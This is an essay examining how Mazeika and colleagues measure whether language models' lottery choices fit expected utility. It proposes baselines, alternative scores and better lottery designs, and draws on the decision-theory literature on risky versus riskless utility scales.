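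How much an error affects choices also depends on the other option. Moving the 75/25 lottery from 0.80 to 0.53 makes almost no difference when the alternative is a catastrophe at −2, because the model picks the lottery almost every time either way. When the alternative is a sure outcome at 0.7, the model goes from picking the lottery 56% of the time to 40%, so the sure outcome becomes the more common choice.

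An error of a given size also affects choices more when the utilities are less noisy. If every standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same error would cut the lottery's share against the outcome at 0.7 from 76% to 11%. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models gave more decisive answers, so if the utilities are standardized, the same error in utility probably means a larger error in predicted choices for a capable model than for a weak one. A fall in the published error as models improve could then overstate how much the predictions of their choices improve.

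### Details missing from the published description

Mazeika and colleagues described the test for standard lotteries in their February 2025 preprint and repeated the description almost word for word in the NeurIPS version. In the later version, they don't state how many lotteries they used, which outcomes went into them or what the probabilities were. Their only example is a coin flip between $100 and $0. They also don't say whether they fitted the lotteries jointly with the sure outcomes or whether they standardized the utilities. Their code and data are in a public repository, where anyone who wants to reproduce the score would have to look for these settings. According to the NeurIPS checklist, most of the major results come with bootstrap confidence intervals (ranges estimated by resampling the data), but the text gives no interval for this error.

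The choice of lotteries could change the score a great deal. In a coin flip between outcomes with utilities of 0.4 and 0.5, any value between the two is within 0.05 of the prediction, so even a model that ignored the odds would do well. A model that always valued a lottery at its better outcome would be off by 0.8 on the coin flip between A and B, but by only 0.08 if the chance of A were 95%. Researchers who picked outcomes of similar value, or very lopsided odds, would therefore get low errors from almost any model. A list of money gambles would also test something narrower than a list that mixed outcomes as different as kayaks and poverty rates.

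These gaps matter less for comparisons between language models. If every model faced the same lotteries and the researchers scaled all the utilities the same way, which seems likely, a lower error still means a closer match on that set of lotteries. The absolute size of the error is much harder to interpret.

### Other ways to score the same data

For standard lotteries, Mazeika and colleagues report only the mean absolute error and its correlation with a measure of capability. Several other scores could be computed without asking the language models any new questions.

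The signed error is the lottery utility minus the predicted utility, so it shows the direction of each miss. In the worked example, the signed errors are −0.12 and −0.27, which average about −0.20. A negative average means that the model values lotteries less than its utilities for the outcomes imply, a kind of risk aversion that the expected utility property rules out. Ordinary caution about money doesn't make the signed error negative. The agent who valued a coin flip for $100 the same as $40 in hand would have a signed error of zero, because its utilities already reflect its caution.

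Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a signed average. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. If a language model did the same, its average error could be zero. Reporting the errors separately for lotteries over good outcomes and lotteries over bad ones would reveal this pattern.

Another option is to plot lottery utility against predicted utility and measure the slope of the best-fitting line. Expected utility requires a slope of 1 and a line through the origin. In the example the slope is 0.25/0.4, or about 0.63. A flat discount on all gambles would lower the whole line but keep the slope at 1, while ignoring the odds would make the slope 0. Changing the unit of utility doesn't affect the slope, so the utilities don't need to be standardized.

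The slope works this well only because both lotteries share the same outcomes. Across lotteries with different outcomes, even a model that ignored the odds would show a clearly positive slope, since lotteries between good outcomes are worth more than lotteries between bad ones at any odds. To avoid this, the researchers would have to vary the probabilities while keeping the outcomes fixed. Noise in the fitted utilities of the sure outcomes also flattens the slope, even for a perfect expected utility maximizer. Still, a slope measured at fixed outcomes would probably be the most useful addition to the published score, because it directly measures whether the model responds to probabilities by the right amount.

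The researchers could also ask whether the lottery utilities fit expected utility with some other values for the outcomes. In the example they do, with A at 0.78 and B at −0.22. A coin flip between them would then be worth 0.28 and the 75/25 lottery 0.53, as the choices imply. Some pair of values will always fit two lotteries over two outcomes, so a test needs a third lottery. If these values hold, a lottery with a 25% chance of A should be worth about 0.03. With a longer list of lotteries, the researchers could solve for the outcome utilities that best fit all of them and report the remaining error. A small error would mean that the risky choices are consistent with one another, whether or not they are consistent with the riskless ones.

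Mazeika and colleagues use a best-fit comparison of this kind in another experiment, which tests whether models value some states as means to an end. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out if he works hard, and the chances are 20% and 80% if he doesn't. They compare the model's utilities for the four states with the best-fitting value function, which derives the value of each starting state from rewards at the endings. This test is more lenient than the lottery test because they can adjust the rewards to fit, while the lottery test's predicted utilities come entirely from earlier choices.

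The remaining alternatives measure errors in choices instead of utilities. Held-out choice accuracy would be the share of new comparisons in which a lottery's predicted utility correctly predicts which option the language model picks more often. In the worked example, accuracy is 100% despite the mean error of 0.20. The predicted utilities favour the coin flip over the outcome at 0.1 and the outcome at 0.9 over the 75/25 lottery, and the model picks the favoured option more often in both comparisons. Accuracy needs no unit and is easy to compare with the 92.0% that GPT-4o's fitted utilities achieve on sure outcomes. If the researchers calculated it once with the lottery utilities and once with the predicted ones, the difference would also show how much accuracy is lost by assuming expected utility. However, it has the same weaknesses as utility-model accuracy.

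The paper's closest measure to this is a score for open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. Mazeika and colleagues count how often the model names its highest-utility option, which the largest models do more than 60% of the time. These questions involve only sure outcomes, so the score gives no direct evidence about lotteries.

Log-likelihood also accounts for the strength of preference. It is the average logarithm of the probability that the fitted utilities assigned to each answer the language model gave. With the sign reversed, lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693. In the example, the predicted utilities give the coin flip a 66% chance of beating its sure outcome and the 75/25 lottery a 44% chance, while the observed shares are 60% and 30%. These predictions score 0.668. The lottery utilities reproduce the observed shares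 exactly and score 0.642, the best possible for these answers. The predicted utilities, which assume expected utility, therefore achieve about half of the possible improvement over guessing, even though their accuracy was perfect.

Unlike the published score, log-likelihood requires a standard deviation for each lottery to turn utilities into probabilities. The expected utility property specifies only the mean, so the researchers would have to take the standard deviation from the fit to the lottery choices or assume one. A poor assumption would lower a model's score even if its lottery utilities were exactly right.

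## What size of error is informative

Mazeika and colleagues plot their language models' expected-utility errors on an axis that runs from 0.3 to 1.0. To judge whether 0.3 is a small error, readers would need to know how far apart the model's utilities typically are and what error a model would get by valuing lotteries with a crude rule of thumb, but the chart doesn't show either.

### Which unit the error is in

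Because the error scales with the utilities, an error of 0.3 is small if the utilities of the sure outcomes range from −3 to 3 but large if they range from −0.3 to 0.3. To compare errors across models, researchers have to fix the unit of utility the same way for each model, and there are two obvious ways to do this.

One way to fix the unit of utility is to standardize the sure outcomes' utilities. The other is to set the noise in the model's choices to 1. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of grafting beliefs from one training checkpoint of a model to another, borrows the set-up of Mazeika's team and uses the second method. It gives every item a standard deviation of 1 and lets the means spread out as far as needed to fit the choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* centres its fitted utilities at zero, which fixes the zero point but not the unit.

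The noise unit would be a poor choice for the lottery test, because a model with no preferences would get a low error. If a respondent answers "A" or "B" at random, all its choice shares are close to 0.5, so its fitted utilities are close together. With about 36 comparisons per option and 20 answers per comparison, those utilities would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, and the expected-utility error would be below 0.1. A decisive model whose utilities have a standard deviation of 4 in the same unit, and whose lottery utilities are off by a tenth of that, would have an error of 0.4 and so appear much worse than the random respondent. Dividing each error by the standard deviation of the respondent's own utilities gives 0.1 for the decisive model and about 1 for the random one.

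The noise unit also depends on the sampling temperature. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that the standard rule for sampling a model's answers is equivalent to a random utility model in which the temperature sets the size of the noise. Halving the temperature would therefore double every utility and the error, without changing the model. As the temperature approaches zero, the noise disappears and only the ranking is left. The temperature check by Mazeika's team wouldn't detect this rescaling, because it reports correlations, which stay the same when all the utilities double.

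Mazeika and colleagues don't state the unit of their chart, but its range of −3 to 3 suggests that the utilities have a standard deviation of about 1. So do the five sample utilities in one of their diagrams, which lie between −0.76 and 0.92, and their plot of how GPT-4o values different amounts of wellbeing for various people, which runs from about −2 to 2. These details don't settle it, because utilities spread evenly between −3 and 3 would have a standard deviation of 1.7. The calculations below assume a standard deviation of 1, and their results scale in proportion to it.

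### What simple rules would score

The figures in this section are new calculations, not results from *Utility Engineering*. The calculations assume that every lottery has two outcomes, whose utilities are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They leave out the noise in the fitted utilities, which would raise most of the scores somewhat. They use only the fact that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s has a mean absolute value of s√(2/π), or about 0.80s.

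For a coin flip, the predicted utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, so its variance is 1/2 and its standard deviation is 0.71.

- **A value unrelated to the outcomes.** Suppose the lottery utilities have the same spread as the sure outcomes but no connection to what is in the lottery. The difference between lottery utility and predicted utility then has a variance of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22. The average error is 0.80 × 1.22, or 0.98.
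- **The overall average.** If the model values every lottery at 0, the middle of the scale, the error is the absolute size of the predicted utility. That averages 0.80 × 0.71, or 0.56.
- **The better outcome.** If the model values a coin flip as if it were sure to get the better result, it overshoots by half the gap between the two outcomes. The gap has a standard deviation of √2 and an average size of 1.13, so the average error is again 0.56.

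On coin flips, a model that ignores the prizes and values every lottery at the overall average has the same error as one that overvalues them by counting only the better outcome. Coin flips also cannot show whether a model uses the stated probabilities, because a model that always takes the midpoint of the two outcomes gets the right answer and has zero error.

For other odds, suppose the first outcome has a stated probability of p and the model gives it weight w. The error is then |w − p| times the gap between the two outcomes' utilities. Under the midpoint rule, w is always 1/2. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, it differs from 1/2 by 1/4 on average. With an average gap of 1.13, the average error is 1/4 × 1.13, or 0.28.

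The same formula applies to other rules. A model might value a lottery at its more likely outcome alone. Its error is then the smaller probability times the gap, which also averages 0.28. Or it might respond to the odds only half as strongly as it should, for example by giving an outcome with a 90% chance a weight of 70%. That halves the midpoint error to 0.14.

| How the model values a lottery | Coin flips only | Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
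|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to its outcomes | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| At the overall average | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| At its better outcome | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| At its likelier outcome (either one if tied) | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| At the plain midpoint | 0 | 0.28 |
| Responding half as much as it should to the odds | 0 | 0.14 |
| At its expected utility | 0 | 0 |

### What a fall from 1.0 to 0.3 could mean

Under these assumptions, and with evenly spread probabilities, the top of the published axis is close to the score for lottery utilities unrelated to the outcomes, and the bottom is close to the score for the midpoint rule. So scores could fall from the top of the axis to the bottom without any model weighting an outcome by its probability.

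A weak model might answer more or less at random when offered a "70% chance of a horse, 30% chance of a kayak". A better one values the lottery somewhere between a horse and a kayak. This is progress, since the value now depends on what the lottery contains. But the model could arrive at this value just by reacting to the two items mentioned, and it would then give the same value if the percentages were swapped.

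The fall is also consistent with the interpretation Mazeika's team prefers, that capable models weight outcomes correctly and noise in the estimates accounts for the remaining 0.3. It would be surprising if a model like GPT-4o ignored the odds completely, since even the small reasoning model that Tak and colleagues tested responded to them. But the published error doesn't distinguish a model that weights outcomes by probability from one that blends them without regard to the odds.

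The unknown unit also affects how to interpret an error of 0.3. If the sure outcomes had a standard deviation of 1.7, the midpoint rule, which ignores the odds, would have an error of 0.49, and a model with an error of 0.3 would clearly beat it. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the rule's error would be 0.14, and the same model would do worse than the rule.

### How the choice of lotteries changes the scores

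If most of the lotteries were coin flips, like the single published example, the midpoint rule's error would be close to zero, and an error of 0.3 would mean that the best models failed even to average the utilities of two outcomes accurately. If half the lotteries were coin flips and the other half had evenly spread probabilities, the midpoint rule's error would be 0.14.

Researchers who write lotteries by hand tend to pair similar outcomes, such as two sums of money, which makes the two utilities correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the average gap between the outcomes halves, from 1.13 to 0.56, and the midpoint score for evenly spread probabilities drops from 0.28 to 0.14. An unrelated value would do slightly worse than before, at 1.09 for coin flips, because the average of two similar outcomes varies more than the average of two independent ones. Similar outcomes therefore make blending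 look more impressive, while making it harder to tell whether the model gets the odds right.

Adding outcomes makes less difference. With three independent outcomes, and every combination of probabilities equally likely, a model that averaged the three with equal weights would score 0.30.

Even a sensible random design can produce many uninformative lotteries. The blog post *extracting utility functions from llms*, which reimplements the method, generates 200 lotteries by picking two of 19 outcomes at random and drawing the probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, as in the calculation above. These are not the lotteries behind the published chart. Of the first ten listed, four have odds within five percentage points of 50/50, such as a 52.5% chance of "Gain a new language model feature" and a 47.5% chance of "Help a human avoid a minor inconvenience". With those ten sets of odds and independent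 standard normal utilities, the midpoint rule would score 0.20 instead of 0.28. The difference would probably be small over all 200 lotteries, but a study with a few dozen should calculate the score for its own list.

### Lotteries that would separate weighting from blending

The most direct design keeps the outcomes fixed and varies the odds. In the running example, the kayak has a utility of 0.2 and the horse 1.0. The rules then give these values to a lottery between them:

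| Chance of the horse | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Half the right response | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Likelier outcome | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain midpoint | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If a series of lotteries keeps the same two outcomes and varies only their probabilities, the lottery's utility plotted against probability is a flat line under the midpoint rule, a step if the model goes by the likelier outcome, and a straight slope from one outcome's utility to the other's under expected utility. A few such series, with different pairs of outcomes, would be more informative about probability weighting than a much longer list in which the outcomes and probabilities change together.

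Extreme odds are best for detecting the midpoint rule, whose average error is 0.45 at 90/10 but only 0.11 at 60/40. The pattern is reversed for a rule that uses only the more likely outcome, with an average error of 0.11 at 90/10 and 0.45 at 60/40. At 75/25 both rules have an average error of 0.28. A list needs both extreme and moderately uneven odds to detect both rules.

The outcomes should also be far apart in utility. At 90/10, expected utility and the midpoint rule differ by 0.4 times the gap between the outcomes. A gap of 2 gives a difference of 0.8, while a gap of 0.2 gives only 0.08, which could easily be lost in the noise of the fitted utilities. Since large gaps are harder to measure, researchers should choose pairs with plenty of sure outcomes in between. Those intermediate outcomes also help place the lottery on the utility scale, because the model is likely to give mixed answers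 when it compares them with the lottery.

A model could also respond to the odds while ignoring one of the outcomes. In the blog post, Llama 3.2 had to choose between two lotteries. The first offered a 73.7% chance of saving a human $50 and a 26.3% chance of losing $1,000,000. The second offered a 63.7% chance of having many copies of itself created and a 36.3% chance of saving a human $50. It chose the first and explained that this option had the better chance of saving a human life, 73.7% against 36.3%. It had misread saving $50 as saving a life, and it didn't specifically mention the million dollars. An explanation that a model writes after its answer is weak evidence of how it chose, but comparing the chances of one attractive prize is a plausible shortcut. Researchers could test for it by keeping the prize and its probability fixed and varying the other outcome. In a lottery with a 70%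 chance of the prize, lowering the other outcome's utility by 1 should lower the lottery's value by 0.3 if the model has the expected utility property, and should leave it unchanged if the model uses the shortcut.

Some checks don't need a utility scale. Researchers could ask a model to choose between a lottery with a 70% chance of the horse and a 30% chance of the kayak, and the same lottery with the percentages swapped. A model that prefers the horse and uses the odds should pick the first. A model that follows the midpoint rule would be indifferent. This check can show that a model uses the probabilities, but not that it weights them correctly.

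### Reporting the error against a baseline

Researchers could also make the existing score easier to interpret by dividing it by the error of the midpoint rule on the same lotteries. The unit cancels, so standardizing the utilities doesn't affect the result. A ratio of 0 means the model matches expected utility, and a ratio of 1 means its error is as large as if it had ignored the odds. A model that responds to the odds half as much as it should gets 0.5. Researchers would have to leave out coin flips, since the midpoint rule gets them right by definition.

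A ratio well below 1 is good evidence of probability weighting, but a ratio near 1 doesn't rule it out. In the previous section's worked example, the model plainly valued the lottery with better odds more highly, yet the model and the midpoint rule both had a mean error of about 0.20, so the ratio is about 1. The model also discounted gambles in general, which added as much error as its response to the odds removed.

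Recomputing every prediction with the two percentages swapped, while leaving the model's choices as they are, would help with such cases. With evenly spread probabilities, the swap raises the error from 0 to 0.56 for an expected utility maximizer and from 0.14 to 0.42 for a model that responds half as much as it should to the probabilities. The error stays at 0.28 for a model that takes the midpoint. In the worked example, the swapped prediction for the 75/25 lottery is 0, so the error on that lottery rises from 0.27 to 0.53, which correctly suggests that the model used the odds.

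Mazeika and colleagues ran a similar control in their experiment on whether models value some states as means to an end. When they replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that working hard made a promotion less likely, the fit became much worse and no longer improved with capability. They also used a random respondent as a baseline for utility-model accuracy and random utilities as a baseline for their robustness checks. But they report no baseline for the expected-utility error, and no one else seems to have published one.

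The researchers could fill this gap with little extra work by running the lottery test on their random respondent and on simulated respondents that take GPT-4o's fitted utilities for the sure outcomes and value each lottery at its midpoint, its more likely outcome or its expected utility. Each simulated respondent would get the actual lotteries, with the same number of comparisons and the same scaling as the real models, so the scores wouldn't depend on the assumptions made here about normal distributions and units. The simulated expected utility maximizer would be especially useful, because it would show how close to zero a perfect model's error could get with this amount of data.

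## Why a large error need not refute expected utility

Suppose researchers added the missing baselines and found that a language model's expected-utility error was far above the midpoint rule's. The language model could still be a perfect expected utility maximizer, with utilities spaced differently from the fitted ones. Each prediction averages the fitted utilities of sure outcomes, so it depends on the distances between them, and expected utility theory doesn't guarantee that the Thurstonian model gets those distances right.

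### One error, two claims

Suppose a language model's choices among sure outcomes give a mug, a kayak and a horse fitted utilities of 0, 1 and 3. (These numbers are invented and replace the earlier ones.) A coin flip between the mug and the horse then has a predicted utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But when the researchers offer the coin flip, the model's choices place it level with the kayak, so the lottery utility is 1 and the error is 0.5.

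If we change the horse's utility from 3 to 2, the three outcomes stay in the same order, so the new numbers describe the model's ranking as well as the old ones did. The predicted utility of the coin flip falls to 1, which matches the kayak's, and the error disappears even though the model's choices haven't changed.

Under Mazeika and colleagues' definition, any utilities that rank the sure outcomes in the same order represent the same preferences between them. The expected-utility error therefore tests two claims together, that the model's choices between lotteries maximize the expected value of some utility function and that this function has the same spacing as the utilities fitted to the sure outcomes. A large error means that at least one of these claims is false, but it doesn't show which.

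Economists call this a joint-hypothesis problem. For example, a test of whether share prices reflect all available information also tests the researcher's assumption about what normal returns are.

To test expected utility alone, researchers would ask whether there is any increasing function f for which every lottery L satisfies

f(U(L)) = Σ p(o) f(U(o))

In the example, f leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and maps 3 to 2. Mazeika and colleagues test the special case in which f changes nothing.

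### What no relabelling can repair

This freedom has limits. Suppose the researchers offer the same model two more lotteries:

- **Kayak lottery:** a 50% chance of the kayak and a 50% chance of the mug.
- **Horse lottery:** a 25% chance of the horse and a 75% chance of the mug.

The model prefers the kayak lottery. Together with its indifference between the sure kayak and the coin flip, this preference violates the independence axiom.

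We can treat the horse lottery as having two stages. Half the time it gives the mug, and the other half it gives a coin flip between the mug and the horse. The kayak lottery also gives the mug half the time, but gives the kayak the other half. The only difference is that one lottery has the kayak where the other has the coin flip, and the model is indifferent between the kayak and the coin flip. Under independence, it should therefore be indifferent between the two lotteries.

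The same conflict appears in the utilities. Indifference between the kayak and the coin flip requires

U(kayak) = 0.5 U(horse) + 0.5 U(mug)

and preferring the kayak lottery requires

0.5 U(kayak) + 0.5 U(mug) > 0.25 U(horse) + 0.75 U(mug)

Subtracting 0.5 U(mug) from both sides of the second line and doubling the result gives U(kayak) > 0.5 U(horse) + 0.5 U(mug), which contradicts the first line. So no utilities for the three outcomes can satisfy both lines, whatever their spacing.

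Like the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the argument assumes that the model treats a two-stage lottery and its one-stage equivalent as the same. A model that multiplied probabilities incorrectly could produce the same pattern. It would still not be handling risk as the theory requires, and relabelling the outcomes would not fix that.

Researchers can't observe exact indifference in real choice data, but they can look for strict preferences in opposite directions. For instance, the model might pick the coin flip over the kayak 65% of the time but also pick the kayak lottery over the horse lottery 65% of the time. The usual 20 answers per pair would be too few, because an indifferent model would pick the coin flip at least 13 times in about 13% of experiments. With 200 independent answers, 65% is more than four standard errors from an even split.

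### Distances from noise and distances from lotteries

Chance can be part of an option, as when a coin decides between the mug and the horse, or part of the act of choosing, as when a model picks the same option only 16 times out of 20. Researchers can use either kind of chance to measure distances between utilities. The economist Gerard Debreu studied scales based on choice probabilities in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) and scales based on coin flips in *Cardinal Utility for Even-chance Mixtures of Pairs of Sure Prospects* (1959).

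The noise-based scale originated in psychology. If people confuse one pair of weights more often than another, the weights in the first pair presumably feel closer together. Thurstone's 1927 law turned such confusions into distances without using gambles, taking the variability of the judgements as its unit. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, applied similar reasoning to decisions, starting from the observation that people do not always make the same choice from the same options.

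Choice probabilities can define distances on their own only if they satisfy a consistency condition. Suppose a model chooses the horse over the kayak more reliably than it chooses a cloud storage account over the mug. The gap between horse and kayak is then larger than the gap between storage account and mug. It follows that the gap between horse and storage account is larger than the gap between kayak and mug, so the model should choose the horse over the storage account more reliably than the kayak over the mug.

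Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance, so the fit has to separate utility gaps from noise by assuming that the noise is normally distributed. Suppose a model chooses the kayak over the mug 84% of the time, the horse over the kayak 97.7% of the time, and the horse over the mug 99.9% of the time. If all the variances are equal, these shares give the mug, kayak and horse utilities of 0, 1 and 3. If the variances can differ, the horse's utility could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 4.7 and still fit all three shares, with the mug and kayak kept at 0 and 1. The predicted utility of a coin flip between the mug and the horse would then range from about 1.15 to 2.4. Comparisons with hundreds of other outcomes narrow this range a great deal, but the example shows how much the utility gaps depend on the assumptions about noise.

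The reliability of a choice also may not reflect how much better one option is. Almost any agent will choose $1,001 over $1,000 every time because the comparison is easy, even though the difference is trivial. The same agent might waver between a horse and a kayak while caring a good deal about which it gets. Davidson and Marschak recognised that a theory based on choice frequencies fails where preference is absolute and the agent always makes the same choice.

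The two scales could be far apart for money, for example. According to Weber's law, from the psychology of perception, the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed fraction of the total. Someone who can barely tell 100 grams from 102 can barely tell 1,000 grams from 1,020. If a language model's choices about money were noisy in the same way, its fitted utilities would rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase, for example from 2 for $100 to 3 for $1,000 and 4 for $10,000. A coin flip between $100 and $10,000 would then have a predicted utility of 3, the same as $1,000 for certain.

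Suppose the model values gambles at their average payout, as Qwen3-4B roughly did in the experiment by Tak and colleagues. It would then value the coin flip at $5,050, which has a utility of 3.7 on the fitted scale. The error would be 0.7, even though the model maximizes expected utility exactly, with utility equal to the number of dollars.

Sinn (1985), in *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory*, proposed that the two scales are connected. From Weber's law, he derived the hypothesis that a short-sighted expected utility maximizer has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that its willingness to gamble a given fraction of its wealth doesn't depend on how wealthy it is. This psychological hypothesis may be true of people, but an agent can satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms without conforming to it.

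There is some direct evidence that the strength of language models' preferences is less stable than their order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gave twelve models menus of assets with different returns and risks. Adding a third asset that was clearly worse than one already on the menu could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, though the order of its preferences stayed relatively stable. Mazeika's team always offers two options, so this exact effect can't arise in their data. But the result suggests that a model's choice shares can shift for reasons unrelated to the value of the outcomes, and those shares determine the distances that the lottery test averages.

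### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

Decision theorists had a similar argument about people long before anyone tested language models. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gave economists a utility scale with meaningful distances, and a natural interpretation was that those distances measure strength of preference. If Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on a traveller's utility scale, perhaps the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam three times as strongly as Cardiff to Bangkok.

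In a 1954 article, the economist Daniel Ellsberg separated this older notion of measurable utility from the new one. According to *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007), economists eventually agreed that the distances on the lottery-based scale are mathematically well defined but do not measure how good the outcomes are.

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) gives the example of a person who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin flip between eight oranges and none. The coin flip yields four oranges on average, so this person is risk-averse by the standard definition. But suppose that going from no oranges to three matters exactly as much to them as going from three to eight. Then three oranges are halfway in value between none and eight, and the person values the coin flip at the average value of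 its results. They have less and less use for extra oranges, but the gamble itself doesn't bother them.

Dyer and Sarin therefore use two functions. A value function v measures strength of preference, so that v(w) − v(x) exceeds v(y) − v(z) when the person's preference for w over x is stronger than their preference for y over z. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function u describes their choices between lotteries. The two are connected by a curve that turns value into risky utility:

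u(x) = u_v(v(x))

If the curve is a straight line, the person is relatively risk-neutral, like the orange eater. If it flattens as value increases, the person is relatively risk-averse, meaning they dislike gambles even after allowing for how much they value each result. All of these people satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

The mug, kayak and horse fit this scheme if their fitted utilities of 0, 1 and 3 measure strength of preference. The value halfway between the mug and the horse is 1.5, but the model would accept a kayak worth 1 in place of the coin flip. Dyer and Sarin would classify the model as relatively risk-averse, and the shortfall of 0.5 is the expected-utility error. A negative signed error is therefore compatible with the axioms, although an earlier section described it as a kind of risk aversion that the expected utility property rules out. It violates the property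 only if the fitted utilities are the ones that expected utility theory averages.

Some theorists wanted to rule out the difference by definition, proposing that one preference is stronger than another if the person's choices between coin flips imply it. The economist John Harsanyi argued that preferences over lotteries should depend only on how strongly a person feels about the outcomes. Ellsberg and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn rejected this approach because risk plays no part in the axioms for strength of preference. Dyer and Sarin also cite Sarin's result that the proposed definition is valid only under a condition that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not include. Agreement between the scales is therefore an extra assumption in the lottery test, even if it seems natural.

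Dyer and Sarin's strength of preference ultimately rested on introspection, which observed choices could not verify. Mazeika's team avoids that difficulty by deriving its noise-based scale entirely from choices. *Choice-Based Cardinal Utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) attributes a similar position to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, in which utilities represent differences in preference but still have an empirical connection to choice. However, utility differences observed through choices still need not match the ones that govern gambles.

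### Do the two scales agree in people?

Abdellaoui and his co-authors measured both kinds of utility in the same people. They interviewed 50 economics students in France individually, excluded three who had misunderstood the task, and asked the other 47 about sums that started at 5,000 francs (about $850).

They obtained one scale from gambles. Each student compared a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, with 2,000 otherwise, to a one-third chance of a larger sum, with 1,000 otherwise. The researchers adjusted the larger sum until the student found the two gambles equally attractive, which happened at 8,048 francs on average. They then repeated this with each student's answer in place of the 5,000 francs, and the average rose to 11,002 francs and then 14,244. Each increase makes up for the same loss of 1,000 francs at the same odds, so each adds the same utility. This is true even if the student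 gives a one-third chance more or less than one-third weight.

The other scale involved no gambles. Students named the sum that improved on their own first answer (8,048 francs on average) as much as that answer improved on 5,000 francs. Their answers averaged 11,482 francs at this step and 15,076 at the next. These sums are slightly higher than those from the gambles, but Abdellaoui and colleagues found no statistically significant difference at any step.

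The researchers worried that students might have used the same mental shortcut for both sets of questions, so they asked 34 of them what sure amount was as good as a gamble between the top sum on their scale and 5,000 francs. The answers agreed with the earlier scales when the chance of winning the top sum was one-third, but not when it was two-thirds. In the two-thirds case, the average answer was 13,329 francs. If 5,000 francs has a utility of 0 and the top sum has a utility of 1, that amount should have a utility of 2/3 under expected utility. Interpolating between the averages from the first set of gambles gives only about 0.45.

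Prospect theory explains the mismatch by assuming that people distort probabilities. Earlier research had found that people typically treat a two-thirds chance like a chance of about 51%, but treat a one-third chance roughly correctly. When Abdellaoui and colleagues corrected for this, all four ways of measuring utility agreed. The agreement is more impressive because they took the 51% from other studies rather than fitting it to their own data.

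So for these students the spacing of the riskless scale seems to have been right, and expected utility was wrong. This counts against routinely attributing large errors to mismatched scales. If a language model distorted probabilities in the same way and failed the lottery test, it would fail because it violates expected utility. Whether it failed would depend on which odds the researchers chose, since lotteries with a one-third chance of the better outcome would show almost no error.

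This evidence is limited because it compares group averages, as the individual data were too noisy for significant results. The sums were also hypothetical, and a sample of 47 could miss a modest difference between the scales. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a study by Stalmeier and Bezembinder in which risky and riskless judgements about health outcomes, defined by the percentage of time a person suffers from migraine, gave similar results when analysed with prospect theory. But older studies that assumed expected utility had found clear differences between risky and riskless scales. Those differences were no larger than the ones between two methods of measuring risky utility, so distorted probabilities may have caused them too.

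More importantly, the riskless scale in this experiment came from students' direct comparisons of differences in money, not from how inconsistently they chose. The result makes it more plausible that strength of preference and risky utility share a scale, but it is not evidence that choice noise measures either of them. Researchers could ask a language model the same kind of direct question, such as whether going from a mug to a kayak is a bigger improvement than going from a kayak to a horse, and compare the answers with its fitted utilities.

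### Fitting a curve between the scales

Researchers can separate the two claims by estimating the function f from some of the lotteries and testing it on the rest. They would first fit utilities to the sure outcomes, then hold those fixed while placing the lotteries on the same scale. Next, they would use some of the lotteries to find a single increasing f that makes each lottery's utility match the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If the same f also works for the remaining lotteries, the choices are consistent with expected utility, and the original error came from the spacing of the scale.

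The simplest useful curve has one adjustable number, k:

f(U) = (1 − e^(−kU)) / k

Dyer and Sarin discuss this exponential family because other theorists had argued that a rational person's attitude to risk should take this form relative to their strength of preference. A positive k makes the curve flatten at higher utilities, and a negative k makes it steepen. As k approaches zero, the curve becomes a straight line, which gives the original test.

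In the example, the coin flip between the mug and the horse has the same expected utility as the kayak when k is about 0.48. That one lottery determines the curve, which then predicts the values of all the others. The table shows each prediction converted back to the original scale, where the mug, kayak and horse are at 0, 1 and 3.

| Lottery | Predicted utility without the curve | Predicted utility with the curve |
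|---|---|---|
| 50% horse, 50% mug (used to fit the curve) | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 25% horse, 75% mug | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 50% kayak, 50% mug | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 75% horse, 25% mug | 2.25 | 1.77 |
| 50% horse, 50% kayak | 2.00 | 1.77 |

If the model's lottery utilities are close to the right-hand column, it is maximizing expected utility on a scale with a smaller gap between kayak and horse. If it values the 50% chance of a kayak at 0.60 and the 25% chance of a horse at 0.44, no increasing curve can fit both values, because expected utility requires them to be equal. In that case, the prediction error reflects the same violation of independence.

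Converting the results back to the original scale is important because a curve can make errors look small just by squeezing the utilities together, as a change of unit can. The researchers could then report the error on the held-back lotteries with and without the curve. The difference would estimate how much of the original error came from the scale, and the remaining error would come from violations of expected utility and noise.

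The researchers would also need lotteries with several different pairs of outcomes. Suppose every lottery is between the mug and the horse and only the odds change. Some curve will then perfectly fit any model that values the lottery more as the chance of the horse increases, because the researchers can bend the curve to match whatever the model does. The test proposed in the previous section has this problem. Expected utility predicts a straight line when lottery utility is plotted against probability, but a bent line could come from either distorted probabilities or a scale with the wrong spacing.

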